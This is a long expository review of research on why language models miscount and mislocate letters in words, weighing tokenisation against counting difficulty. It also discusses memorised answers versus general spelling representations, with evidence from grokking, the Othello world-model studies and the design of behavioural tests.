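The number of tokens in a word made almost no difference to how accurately GPT-4o counted a letter in it. The number of times the letter occurred mattered far more, and the models tended to undercount. GPT-4o's accuracy at locating a letter fell sharply as the token containing it got longer. Long tokens seem to make a letter's position in the word harder to recover.

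That second result is clearest for GPT-4o. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position predicted errors in finding its first occurrence better than token length did. For the last occurrence, the correlation with token length almost disappears in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. These weaker models may have been guessing. In this task models tended to name a position too far to the right, which helps when the last occurrence is near the end of the word.

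### The case that counting is the obstacle

Uzan and Pinter's counting results agree with an earlier study of repeated letters. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to list the letters in each of 10,000 random words and how often each letter appeared. A model failed on a word if it got any letter's count wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models of 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

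Counting errors barely correlated with how common a word was (−0.05 to 0.02) and correlated only modestly with its number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). They correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72), meaning the word's length minus its number of different letters. Models seldom reported letters that weren't in the word, and they were usually right about letters that occurred once. Fu and colleagues concluded that models can recognise letters but not count them.

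They also found similar error rates for letters that occur twice within one token, like the r's in "berry", and letters that occur once in each of two tokens. They took this as evidence that tokenisation is not the main problem.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that has learned which letters each token contains, but not how many times, would do well on single letters and fail on double ones. So when both occurrences are in one token, the errors could come from incomplete knowledge of spelling. Errors are better evidence of a counting problem when the occurrences are in two different tokens, since that knowledge is enough to find one in each and the model only has to add them. But Fu and colleagues mention that models may instead favor the answers 0 and 1 because most letters occur that often in most words. The prompt may also have caused some errors, since its worked example,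 as printed in the paper, is "strawberry" and leaves the t out of the list of counts.

The tendency to answer "one" makes many counting scores hard to interpret. Xu and Ma asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. The letter always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so a program that always prints "1" would have been right for at least 78% of the words. GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 82.4%. The eight open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, did considerably worse, scoring between 27.2% and 60.8%. In a later test of small open models, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, typically "1", for most words.

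The wording of the question also affects accuracy. GPT-4o's score rose from 82.4% to 93.4% when Xu and Ma asked how often the letter "shows up" in the word. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored between 22.4% and 55.4% across six versions of the question. Rewording the question leaves the tokens of the queried word largely unchanged, so something else must cause differences this large.

Extra training produced a narrow skill. After Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 worked examples of letter counting, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at finding a word's length fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. If the training had given the model better access to letters, its accuracy on all three tasks should have improved.

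### What a weak correlation can show

These two correlation studies compare words that a tokeniser splits in different ways. Because every model in them used a tokeniser, neither study compares a model that receives tokens with one that receives letters.

Suppose a model would count correctly in 95% of words if it received letters, and that tokenisation lowers this to 75% for every word, regardless of its number of tokens. Tokenisation would then cause four fifths of the errors, but errors would not correlate with the number of tokens, because a cause that affects all words equally cannot explain why a model gets some words right and others wrong.

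Splitting a word into more tokens can have opposite effects that cancel out. Among words of the same length, more tokens means shorter tokens, whose letters may be easier to recover, but the model then has more partial counts to add up. Longer words also tend to have more tokens, so a simple correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens mixes these effects with the effect of length.

*SyntaxBench* tests whether models can count the letters in a string. Without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens. The paper attributes both results to letters being hidden inside tokens, but words with more tokens are also generally longer, which could also lower accuracy. At the average numbers of letters per token it reports, a four-token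 English word has about 12.7 letters and a four-token random string only about 7.6, so the random strings were probably easier partly because they were shorter.

The benchmark's other comparison, between English words and random strings, is fairer because the two have the same lengths in five of its six tasks. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. This fits the idea that tokenisation hides letters, since random strings have shorter tokens. In the other 172 comparisons, any difference was too small to detect.

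More tokens do not always make counting harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted random strings in a list more accurately than ordinary words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens each. The task requires counting whole items, so it does not depend on knowing the letters inside tokens.

### Separating the letters

A more direct test is to change the input so that each letter is its own token and see whether the answers improve. Two studies did this and reached opposite conclusions.

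Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of their 500 words. They also bypassed the tokeniser's usual merges so that each letter was a separate token. Neither method helped consistently, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenisation does not cause the failures. In a further test, models judged the sentiment of film reviews almost as well from letter-by-letter text as from ordinary text, so they could evidently read such input.

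Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested GPT-4o mini on random strings made up of two letters, such as "abbab". They generated 1,000 strings for each range of lengths and wrote each string in four formats. They asked the model to give the count either directly or after writing a running total for each letter. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

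| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running total | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter in quotation marks, with commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

In the plain format, the tokeniser merges two to four letters into one token. Spaces and commas keep the letters in separate tokens, but the tokeniser often merges a letter with the space or comma, so a token may be a space followed by an "a". Only the quotation marks reliably make each letter a separate token.

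For the longer strings, separating the letters barely helped when the model had to answer directly, and writing a running total did not help when the letters were left unseparated. Together, the two changes raised accuracy from 6.4% to 56.1%. The model needed both access to the individual letters and a way to count them step by step. This supports the view that tokenisation contributes to the errors, but also Fu and colleagues' view that counting is difficult in itself.

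It also helps to explain the disagreement. Xu and Ma's separators made the letters accessible without requiring the model to keep a running total. The words they used averaged about nine letters, and a model may already have learned to spell them, but it cannot have learned to spell a random string of 35 letters in advance.

However, separators also make the input longer, which gives a model more opportunities to lose its place. A plain string of 35 letters takes roughly 9 to 18 tokens. With each letter in quotation marks, it takes at least 69, one for each letter and at least one for each gap. On the longest strings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues tested only with running totals, scored 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. They suspect that the extra tokens made its written reasoning too long.

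Splitting a word into letters also changes how familiar the input is to the model. A list of quoted letters looks like ordinary program code, while a word with a dash after every letter is rare, and a word forced into single-letter tokens is rarer still. Uzan and Pinter avoided separators because, they argued, separators add noise, lengthen the input and make it less like the model's training text. If accessible letters help and unfamiliar input hurts, the two effects can cancel out and produce the null result that Xu and Ma found.

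In Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini with running totals, the longest format gave by far the best results, so extra length cannot explain the gain. Familiarity might explain part of it, because the format that isolates the letters best may also be the one the model has seen most often.

### The same tasks with letters and with words

Another approach keeps the input unchanged and compares each letter task with a matching task on whole words. If a model can count the words in a sentence but not the letters in a word, it can follow instructions to count, and its difficulty is with letters.

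In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B on six such pairs, with 100 prompts per task. Human volunteers scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on every letter task. The table shows GPT-4's scores, measured as accuracy for reordering and counting and as F1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Letters | Words |
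|---|---|---|
| Find words with a given letter, or sentences with a given word | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Replace | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Count | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Insert at a given position | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Delete | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Reorder | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Replacement and counting provide the best evidence that tokenisation causes letter errors. GPT-4 did both almost perfectly with words, which it receives more or less whole, and much worse with letters. Inserting and deleting were difficult with both words and letters. Those tasks often name a position, such as the third word or the third letter, and the models struggled with numbered positions even for words. Tokenisation therefore doesn't explain some of the difficulty in locating letters.

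Reordering letters looks like an exception, but Shin and Kaneko suspect that the models had seen many anagrams in training. The models did worse on long and unfamiliar words. The task was also easier than finding a real anagram, because any rearrangement of the letters counted as correct.

In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) made a similar comparison and added spelling. They tested 13 open models of 7 to 132 billion parameters on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, most of which are single tokens. Each prompt included four worked examples.

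The models spelled these words out very well and were nearly as good at turning spelled-out letters back into words. They did much worse when they had to use the letters. They were far worse at saying whether a word contains a given letter than at saying whether a sentence contains a given word. Adding a letter after every occurrence of another letter was even harder. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 percentage points lower on this task than on adding words to a sentence. Most models also did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was closer in spelling to a third, although nearly all of them could choose the word closer in meaning.

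The same models could write the letters in order, so missing knowledge of spelling cannot explain this gap. Training text contains some words spelled out letter by letter, but to insert a letter, a model has to produce a spelling that it may never have seen. Edman and colleagues question how far the models' knowledge of spelling generalises beyond writing the letters out.

Tokenisation still seems to matter. Edman and colleagues repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants, which average 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the frequent words. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except turning letters back into a word, where they sometimes produced a real word instead, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w". One would expect unfamiliar strings to be harder, so the result is good evidence that short tokens help.

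The "conquer" example suggests another explanation, though. When a model edits a real word, its training favors the normal spelling over the altered one. A random string has no normal spelling to favor. Researchers can only separate these effects properly by testing models that read letters or bytes from the start. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), such models score close to 100% on CUTE's spelling and letter-editing tasks.

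### Models that reason in writing

Letting the models reason in writing before answering was the one change Xu and Ma found that helped all of them. With this change, GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100% on all four of their tasks. They took this as further evidence that tokenisation was not the real barrier.

But written reasoning can work by getting around tokenisation. In one of their examples, Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable" when it answered directly. With reasoning, it first wrote "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and then correctly answered one. Once the letters are in the text, the model can read them as separate tokens. The correct answer shows that the model had learned the spelling, but not that it could use this knowledge without writing the letters out.

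Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer difficult questions. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested how well this works on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as decoding ciphers, hiding digits in phone numbers, and reading the board in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on some of these tasks. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are not. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much o4-mini reasons.

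| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a text from keystrokes, including deletions | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32% | 97% | 77% | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Hide sensitive digits | 59% | 98% | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| Find diagonal lines in Gomoku | 34% | 94% | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
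| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25% | 40% | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% |

GPT-5 solved most of the tasks almost perfectly. It got only 40% of the cipher tasks exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text, so most of its mistakes were small. It aligned the columns of a text table correctly in only 36% of cases.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released more than two years apart and differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparing o4-mini at two reasoning settings is cleaner because the model is the same. More reasoning raised its Gomoku score from 42% to 97%, while its average output grew from 2,069 to 13,037 tokens. In the transcripts, Hou and colleagues saw reasoning models split tokens into single characters before working on them, as Llama 3 did with "confusable".

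They attribute the failures that occur without reasoning mainly to tokenisation, but the tasks do not isolate its effect. Finding a diagonal line also requires keeping track of rows and columns, which would be difficult even for a model that received every stone as a separate token. Reasoning may help with both problems.

More reasoning isn't always better. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did worse on most of the tasks than the ordinary version of the same size. When Hou and colleagues controlled how long it reasoned about biological sequences, its performance peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

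Newer open models can do much of this work without reasoning. In *SyntaxBench*, from October 2026, Qwen3.5 was given four examples and no written reasoning, and its score for counting the letters in a string rose with model size:

- 69.8% with 2 billion parameters
- 88.0% with 9 billion
- 95.8% with 27 billion

Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) did about equally well with and without reasoning on the benchmark's four easier tasks. Qwen3.6 (27 billion) recognised palindromes, words that read the same backwards, with 88.6% accuracy with reasoning and 95.2% without it. But reasoning helped when the prompt contained no examples.

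Counting itself probably isn't what limits current models on short words. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many identical items 205 models could count exactly, and the median measurement was 50, far more than the number of letters in an ordinary word. Counting the r's in a word is a different task, because the model has to pick them out from other letters, but there are rarely more than three.

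Language models still have difficulty locating characters. In the hardest SyntaxBench task, a model is given a text of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, was correct only 6.75% of the time even with written reasoning, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. SyntaxBench covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. The paper recommends using a short program instead, which can do the task perfectly.

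## Memorised answers and general representations of words

A model that correctly counts three r's in "strawberry" may have memorised that answer, or it may have derived it from stored information about the word. Asking the model about another letter or another word reveals the difference.

### Three strategies

GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the bare word "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". A model could use an answer table, a count table or a spelling to get the right letter count from these tokens.

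In answer memorisation, the model has an answer table with one entry for every pair of a question and a word. The entry for "how many r's" and "strawberry" is 3, and the model only has to recognise the sequence of tokens and look it up. That entry doesn't help the model count the e's in "strawberry" or the r's in "blueberry", each of which needs its own entry.

A count table has a row for each token and a column for each letter. If c(t, ℓ) is the number of times the letter ℓ occurs in the token t, the model counts a letter in a word with tokens t₁ to tₘ by adding entries:

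n(ℓ) = c(t₁, ℓ) + … + c(tₘ, ℓ)

For the r's in "strawberry" this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The same rows work for any other word made of these tokens, including one that never occurred in training. They also show that "strawberry" has 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 letters, and that eight of them are different, since eight letters have a total above zero. But the rows don't record the order of the letters, so if "stale" and "steal" are single tokens, their rows are identical.

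The remaining strategy stores the letters of each token in order: s-t, r-a-w and b-e-r-r-y. To count the r's, the model joins the spellings, goes through the ten letters and adds one for each r. To locate the second r, it finds that r is the third letter of "berry" and adds the five letters of "st" and "raw", which gives position 8. A spelling stored in this way is a general word representation because the same procedures work for every word that the model can spell.

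| Question about "strawberry" | Answer table | Count table | Spelling and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many r's? | looks up 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | counts 3 |
| How many letters? | needs a new entry | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 | counts 10 |
| Where is the second r? | needs a new entry | no answer | position 8 |
| What is it backwards? | needs a new entry | no answer | "yrrebwarts" |
| Does it come before "stray" in a dictionary? | needs a new entry | no answer | yes, because w comes before y |

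These tables describe what a model's parameters compute, and are not stored in the model as actual tables. One model can mix them, for example by storing the answer for "strawberry" and adding up the counts for each token in less famous words. The answer table and the count table are the same for a word that is a single token, as "strawberry" with a leading space is for GPT-4o, because the token's count for the letter r is already the answer. Behavioural tests therefore have to use words of several tokens to distinguish an answer table from a count table, and tasks that depend on letter order to distinguish a count table from a spelling.

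### The argument for general representations

The case for expecting spellings rather than stored answers rests on three premises:

1. People can ask a very large number of questions about a word.
2. Most of the answers follow from the word's spelling.
3. A model has limited room to store answers and limited training examples from which to learn them.

Training should therefore favour one encoding that the model can reuse over a separate store for every answer.

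Counting the possible answers supports the first premise. CharBench's four kinds of question have 79 answers per word: a count, a first position and a last position for each of 26 letters, plus the number of different letters. Questions about reversing the word, deleting a letter or comparing the word with another add more. The second premise has exceptions, since spelling only partly determines pronunciation. For example, "read" can rhyme with "bead" or "bed".

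The numbers behind the third premise depend on whether the model stores letter counts for single tokens or answers for whole strings. With 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, a table of letter counts for each token has 50,000 × 26 = 1.3 million entries. The same tokens form 2.5 billion two-token strings, so a table of letter counts for all these strings would need 65 billion entries. Most of the strings are not words, and no model needs them all. But people type names, product codes, misspellings and new words, and nobody can list in advance which strings will come up. With the smaller table, a model can count a letter in any of the 2.5 billion strings by adding the counts for its two tokens.

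For single tokens, storage is hardly a constraint. In Rabe and colleagues' small research model, each embedding has 1,536 numbers, and 26 letter counts would fill less than 2% of that even at one number per count. Training examples are much scarcer, since hardly anyone writes down how many g's are in "table". A model that learned each answer separately would therefore never learn most of them. But one text that spells out "table" provides evidence for all 79 answers, and a worked example of counting letters in "banana" can improve the model's counting procedure for every word.

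The figure of 1.3 million also makes the count table look larger than it is. Each row follows from the spelling of its token, so the table cannot hold more information than the spellings do. If S is a token's spelling and N its row of counts, then

H(N) ≤ H(S)

where H measures uncertainty in bits, as before. A token with six different letters has zeros in 20 of its 26 columns. Its row leaves open the order of the letters, for which there are 6! = 720 possibilities, so the spelling contains up to 9.5 bits more than the row.

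If a model only had to count letters, a table of counts would take less space than a list of spellings. The advantage of spellings is that the model can use the same stored letters to count letters, locate them and reverse their order, and can combine the spellings of known tokens to spell a new word. An ideally compressed table of answers would also be no larger than the list of spellings, but only because it would contain the spellings and procedures for working out the answers.

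### Remembering a fact and remembering an answer

The model still has to remember the spelling, because ordinary text provides only partial clues and the model cannot work out most spellings from a rule, the way it can work out a sum. Every correct answer about letters therefore depends on memory, but the model may remember either a single answer or a fact about the word from which many answers follow.

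Participants in an online discussion arrived at much the same distinction. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (Long, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that GPT-4o cannot count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at them, because it receives the word only as token 101830. The original version concluded that the model could answer only by memorising that this token has three r's.

Several commenters disagreed. One had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write the letters one per line while counting the r's. The model reached three, although it wrote "1st R" next to the a instead of the r. Another commenter wrote that the model has the knowledge it needs but "doesn't know that it should try" to use it.

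Another commenter argued that a model could learn the number of r's even if its training text contained no question of this kind. For instance, computer code might compare the end of "strawberry" with the end of "raspberry", and capitalised or misspelled versions of the word also contain evidence about its letters. The commenter accepted that the model must memorise something. Long accepted that such evidence could teach a model the spelling, and changed the post. In a footnote, Long now calls the original sentence "too strong" and explains that a model could memorise various things that lead to the right answer, but cannot count characters in its input. The original sentence described a stored count, while the corrected version is compatible with all three strategies.

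Long also claimed, more specifically, that a model cannot spell a token it has never seen spelled out. Long's example was "riedenheit", a piece of the German word "Zufriedenheit" (contentment) that is a single token for ChatGPT. Long reported that ChatGPT could not spell it, but the discussion showed that the result depended on the prompt. ChatGPT did spell the string when asked "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?", which suggests that it had stored the letters but could not always retrieve them. It also spelled the string correctly when the prompt had no quotation marks, but the leading space then causes the string to be split into three more common tokens, so this attempt did not test the single token.

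According to the post, ChatGPT also had trouble reversing "riedenheit" and two other rare tokens. One participant suggested that training text contains many spelled-out words but few reversed ones. This would fit a model that learns spelling and reversing as separate skills for each token. A model with a stored spelling and a general procedure for reversing would not need to have seen the word backwards. The commenter who had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo got it to reverse "riedenheit" by telling it to write out seven steps, which included spelling the string, numbering its letters and listing them in reverse. That model uses an older tokeniser, which probably splits the string into several tokens, which would make the test easier than Long's.

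### Objections to the argument

Even if all three premises are true, training may reward only a few famous questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed that Claude had improved on "strawberry" but not on similar questions about other words, and suspected that the question had entered its training data. In late 2024, Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, got "strawberry" right but made mistakes when it counted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence word by word. Three of its first ten counts were wrong, and it had left out six words by that point.

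However, memorised answers to well-known questions cannot explain PaLM's near-perfect spelling of both common and rare English words. Some knowledge of spelling helps a model predict ordinary text, even when the text contains no questions about letters. This explains spelling better than it explains procedures that use spelling, such as letter counting, since Xu and Ma's extra training on that task produced only a narrow skill.

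Partial shortcuts may also be good enough. Always answering "1" is correct for most of Xu and Ma's counting questions. A model can do better by learning which letters a token contains but not how often, and better still with a full count table. As the remaining errors decrease, so does the pressure to learn anything more general. A defender of the argument can reply that shortcuts still fail on identifiable cases, such as double letters, and that training continues to penalise those failures. But Fu and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 failed mainly on repeated letters, so the pressure had not been strong enough. The largest Qwen3.5 model counts letters too accurately to be answering "1" every time, but a count table would be enough to explain its accuracy.

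Finally, a model may have a general representation and not use it. Edman and colleagues' models, for example, spelled words well but struggled with questions about the letters in them. This objection is compatible with the claim that training favours storing spellings, but it shows that a general solution also requires the model to use the spellings it stores.

The other half may be hard for a model that answers immediately, because it has to retrieve the letters and process them within a fixed number of layers, without first writing them out. Long made a similar observation about arithmetic. Language models could easily reverse a number or add numbers written backwards, but doing both at once was much harder for them. Causal interventions on a particular model's hidden states could test whether it uses its stored spellings when it answers directly.

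### From memorising to a general method in modular arithmetic

Large language models are poorly suited to testing whether training can replace stored answers with a general method, because nobody knows exactly which answers were in the training text. Small networks trained on artificial problems avoid this difficulty.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to complete tables of arithmetic operations such as division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. Each number was a separate token without visible digits, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations in which it occurred. Language models must learn about the letters in a token in much the same way.

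The network trained on half of the equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the others before step 100,000. It took almost a million steps to solve those nearly perfectly. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking".

The network did not generalise on every operation. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training equations but failed on the rest, even when it had trained on 95% of the table. For one operation on permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical time to generalisation by 40–50%.

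Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock. It adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. For example, 100 + 50 goes once around the clock and ends at 37.

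In more detail, the network represents a number a by the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k sets how far the hand turns for each unit. It uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the two inputs with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. A single cosine can also be close to 1 for some wrong answers, but the five together distinguish the correct answer from these. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

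Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network's output. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything else, its loss (a measure of error) fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

The network moved from memorising to calculating more gradually than its accuracy suggested. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000, the circular method grew stronger inside the network while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The researchers detected this by removing the five frequencies and measuring the error on the *training* pairs, which rose as the network came to rely on those frequencies. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly only in the last phase, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.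 *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution. A network can therefore have learned something general even when it performs poorly on held-out examples.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to weight decay, a common training setting that pushes parameters towards zero. The circular method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it once both work. This gives the argument's third premise a concrete mechanism, since training can penalise stored answers long before a network runs out of room for them.

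Their networks never made the switch without weight decay or another method of discouraging overly complicated solutions (regularisation). Power and colleagues' network for division did generalise without weight decay, but it trained for up to a million steps on small random batches, and they suggest that this randomness can itself help. They also found that weight decay cut the amount of data a network needed by more than half compared with most other methods they tried.

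Later work has changed parts of this picture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings lead to different mechanisms, even for modular addition. Some simpler networks use every available frequency (56 for addition modulo 113) instead of a handful. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that all these networks share. It is therefore safer to conclude that a network learned a general method than to say exactly which one.

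Networks that learn multiplication also follow a simple pattern, but researchers missed it for some time because they were looking for a different one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime p, leaving out zero, is the same problem for the network as addition modulo p − 1. Only the names of the numbers differ, and the network never receives the names, so the relabelling argument applies to arithmetic too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

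Networks can generalise without the long delay. Nanda and colleagues' networks improved on training and test pairs together when they had enough data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in tasks with images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the delay even in linear regression, a basic statistical method. A sudden late improvement in a language model's spelling or letter counting would therefore not be a reliable sign that it had moved from stored answers to a general method.

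These experiments suggest that a network could learn a general procedure for counting or reversing letters, as it can learn to add. It would still have to learn most spellings one by one. A short rule determines every entry in an addition table, so 30% of the entries can be enough to recover the rest, but no such rule gives the letters of one token from the letters of others.

### A model that encodes an Othello board

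In modular addition, the network learns to answer one kind of question, so Othello is a closer parallel to a representation that can be used to answer many kinds. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. The model received only the sequence of moves, never the board or the rules, and the token numbers did not directly indicate which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

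To check whether the model had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new model on 20 million of the others. Its error rate was only 0.02%, although it had never seen the test sequences. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the positions may have occurred in training. But a model that had only memorised sequences could not have used that.

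Next, the researchers trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong for at least 20.4% of squares. Probes with one additional layer were wrong for 1.7% at the best point in the model. On an untrained model, the same kind of probe was wrong for at least 25.4% of squares, so most of the information came from the model's training and not from the probe.

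They also tested whether the model used this information. They altered its hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the hidden states were left unaltered. For boards that cannot arise in a real game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model could not have stored answers for impossible boards, so it must have computed legal moves from its encoding of the board.

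Li and colleagues concluded that the encoding was nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear one in the same model. Its probes tested whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. As with multiplication, researchers had missed a simple pattern because they described it in the wrong terms, and a probe for letters could miss one for the same reason. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard found that the models encode the board layout in similar ways, and they regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the original studies provided.

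The quality of the encoding depended on the training data. A model trained on about 112,000 games between human players chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe of its hidden states misclassified 9.4% of squares. This model had far fewer training games, which reflected strategy as well as the rules.

The Othello results support the idea that training can produce one internal encoding from which a model works out many different predictions, but Othello is an easier case than spelling. The moves in the input completely determine the board, so the model can compute it in every game, whereas it has to recall a token's letters from training. An accurate encoding of the board also helps to predict nearly every move, while exact knowledge of letters only occasionally helps to predict ordinary text.

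## Tests of behaviour that tell memorising from generalising

Li and colleagues could rule out memorised games because they chose the games used to train their Othello model. People who test a commercial language model seldom know what text it was trained on, but they can choose the questions. If a model correctly answers questions that its training text almost certainly did not contain, it cannot merely be repeating memorised answers.

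The table shows what to expect from a model that uses an answer table, a count table or an ordered spelling. Most results have more than one explanation, so the last column lists other causes that can produce a similar result.

| Test | Answer table | Count table | Ordered spelling | Other causes of a similar result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out words made of familiar tokens | fails | counts letters but cannot locate them | counts and locates letters | guessing the most common answer |
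| Held-out letter (training on r, test on a) | fails | works only if the model already has counts for a | works | training teaches only the range of likely answers |
| Invented word | fails | counts letters | counts and locates letters | failure because the word contains rare tokens |
| Famous word with one letter changed | repeats the famous answer | gives the new count | gives the new count | the model treats the change as a typing error |
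| Spelling, count and position for one word | unrelated errors | counts add up to the word's length | one wrong letter causes matching errors | some words are difficult in every task |
| Common and rare words | better on words that people ask about | better on words with common tokens | better on words with common tokens | rare words are longer and have more tokens |
| Common and rare answers | no difference | no difference | no difference | an uncertain model favours common answers |

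### What guessing scores

Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer is 1 for 800 of them, 2 for 150 and 3 for 50. A program that always prints "1" scores 80%. A model that counts the letters, but gets a quarter of the questions wrong for each answer, scores 75% and ranks below the program. If the test had equal numbers of each answer, the program would score 33% and the model would still score 75%.

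Researchers can make the same correction without changing the test by calculating the accuracy separately for each true answer and averaging the results. This gives (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33% for the program and (75 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 75% for the model.

Several published tests need this correction. On Xu and Ma's questions, always answering "1" is right at least 78% of the time. CharBench balances its words by length, but this does not balance the answers. Uzan and Pinter's results for Mistral 7B look partly like guessing. The model did far better at counting a letter than at the other three tasks, and its counting accuracy fell more steeply with the true count than any other model's (a correlation of −0.53). Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large, scored about ten percentage points lower on counting but may well be the better counter, because its accuracy hardly depended on the true count (−0.01).

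In Fu and colleagues' test, a program that lists a word's different letters and writes "1" beside each would fail on every word with a repeated letter and no others. The models' errors also depended on repeated letters.

In other tests, a different guess works best. The question in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) is always how many times the most frequent letter appears in a ten-character word. The answer is 2 for "government" and "university" and 4 for "experience", so always answering "2" would probably score best among fixed answers.

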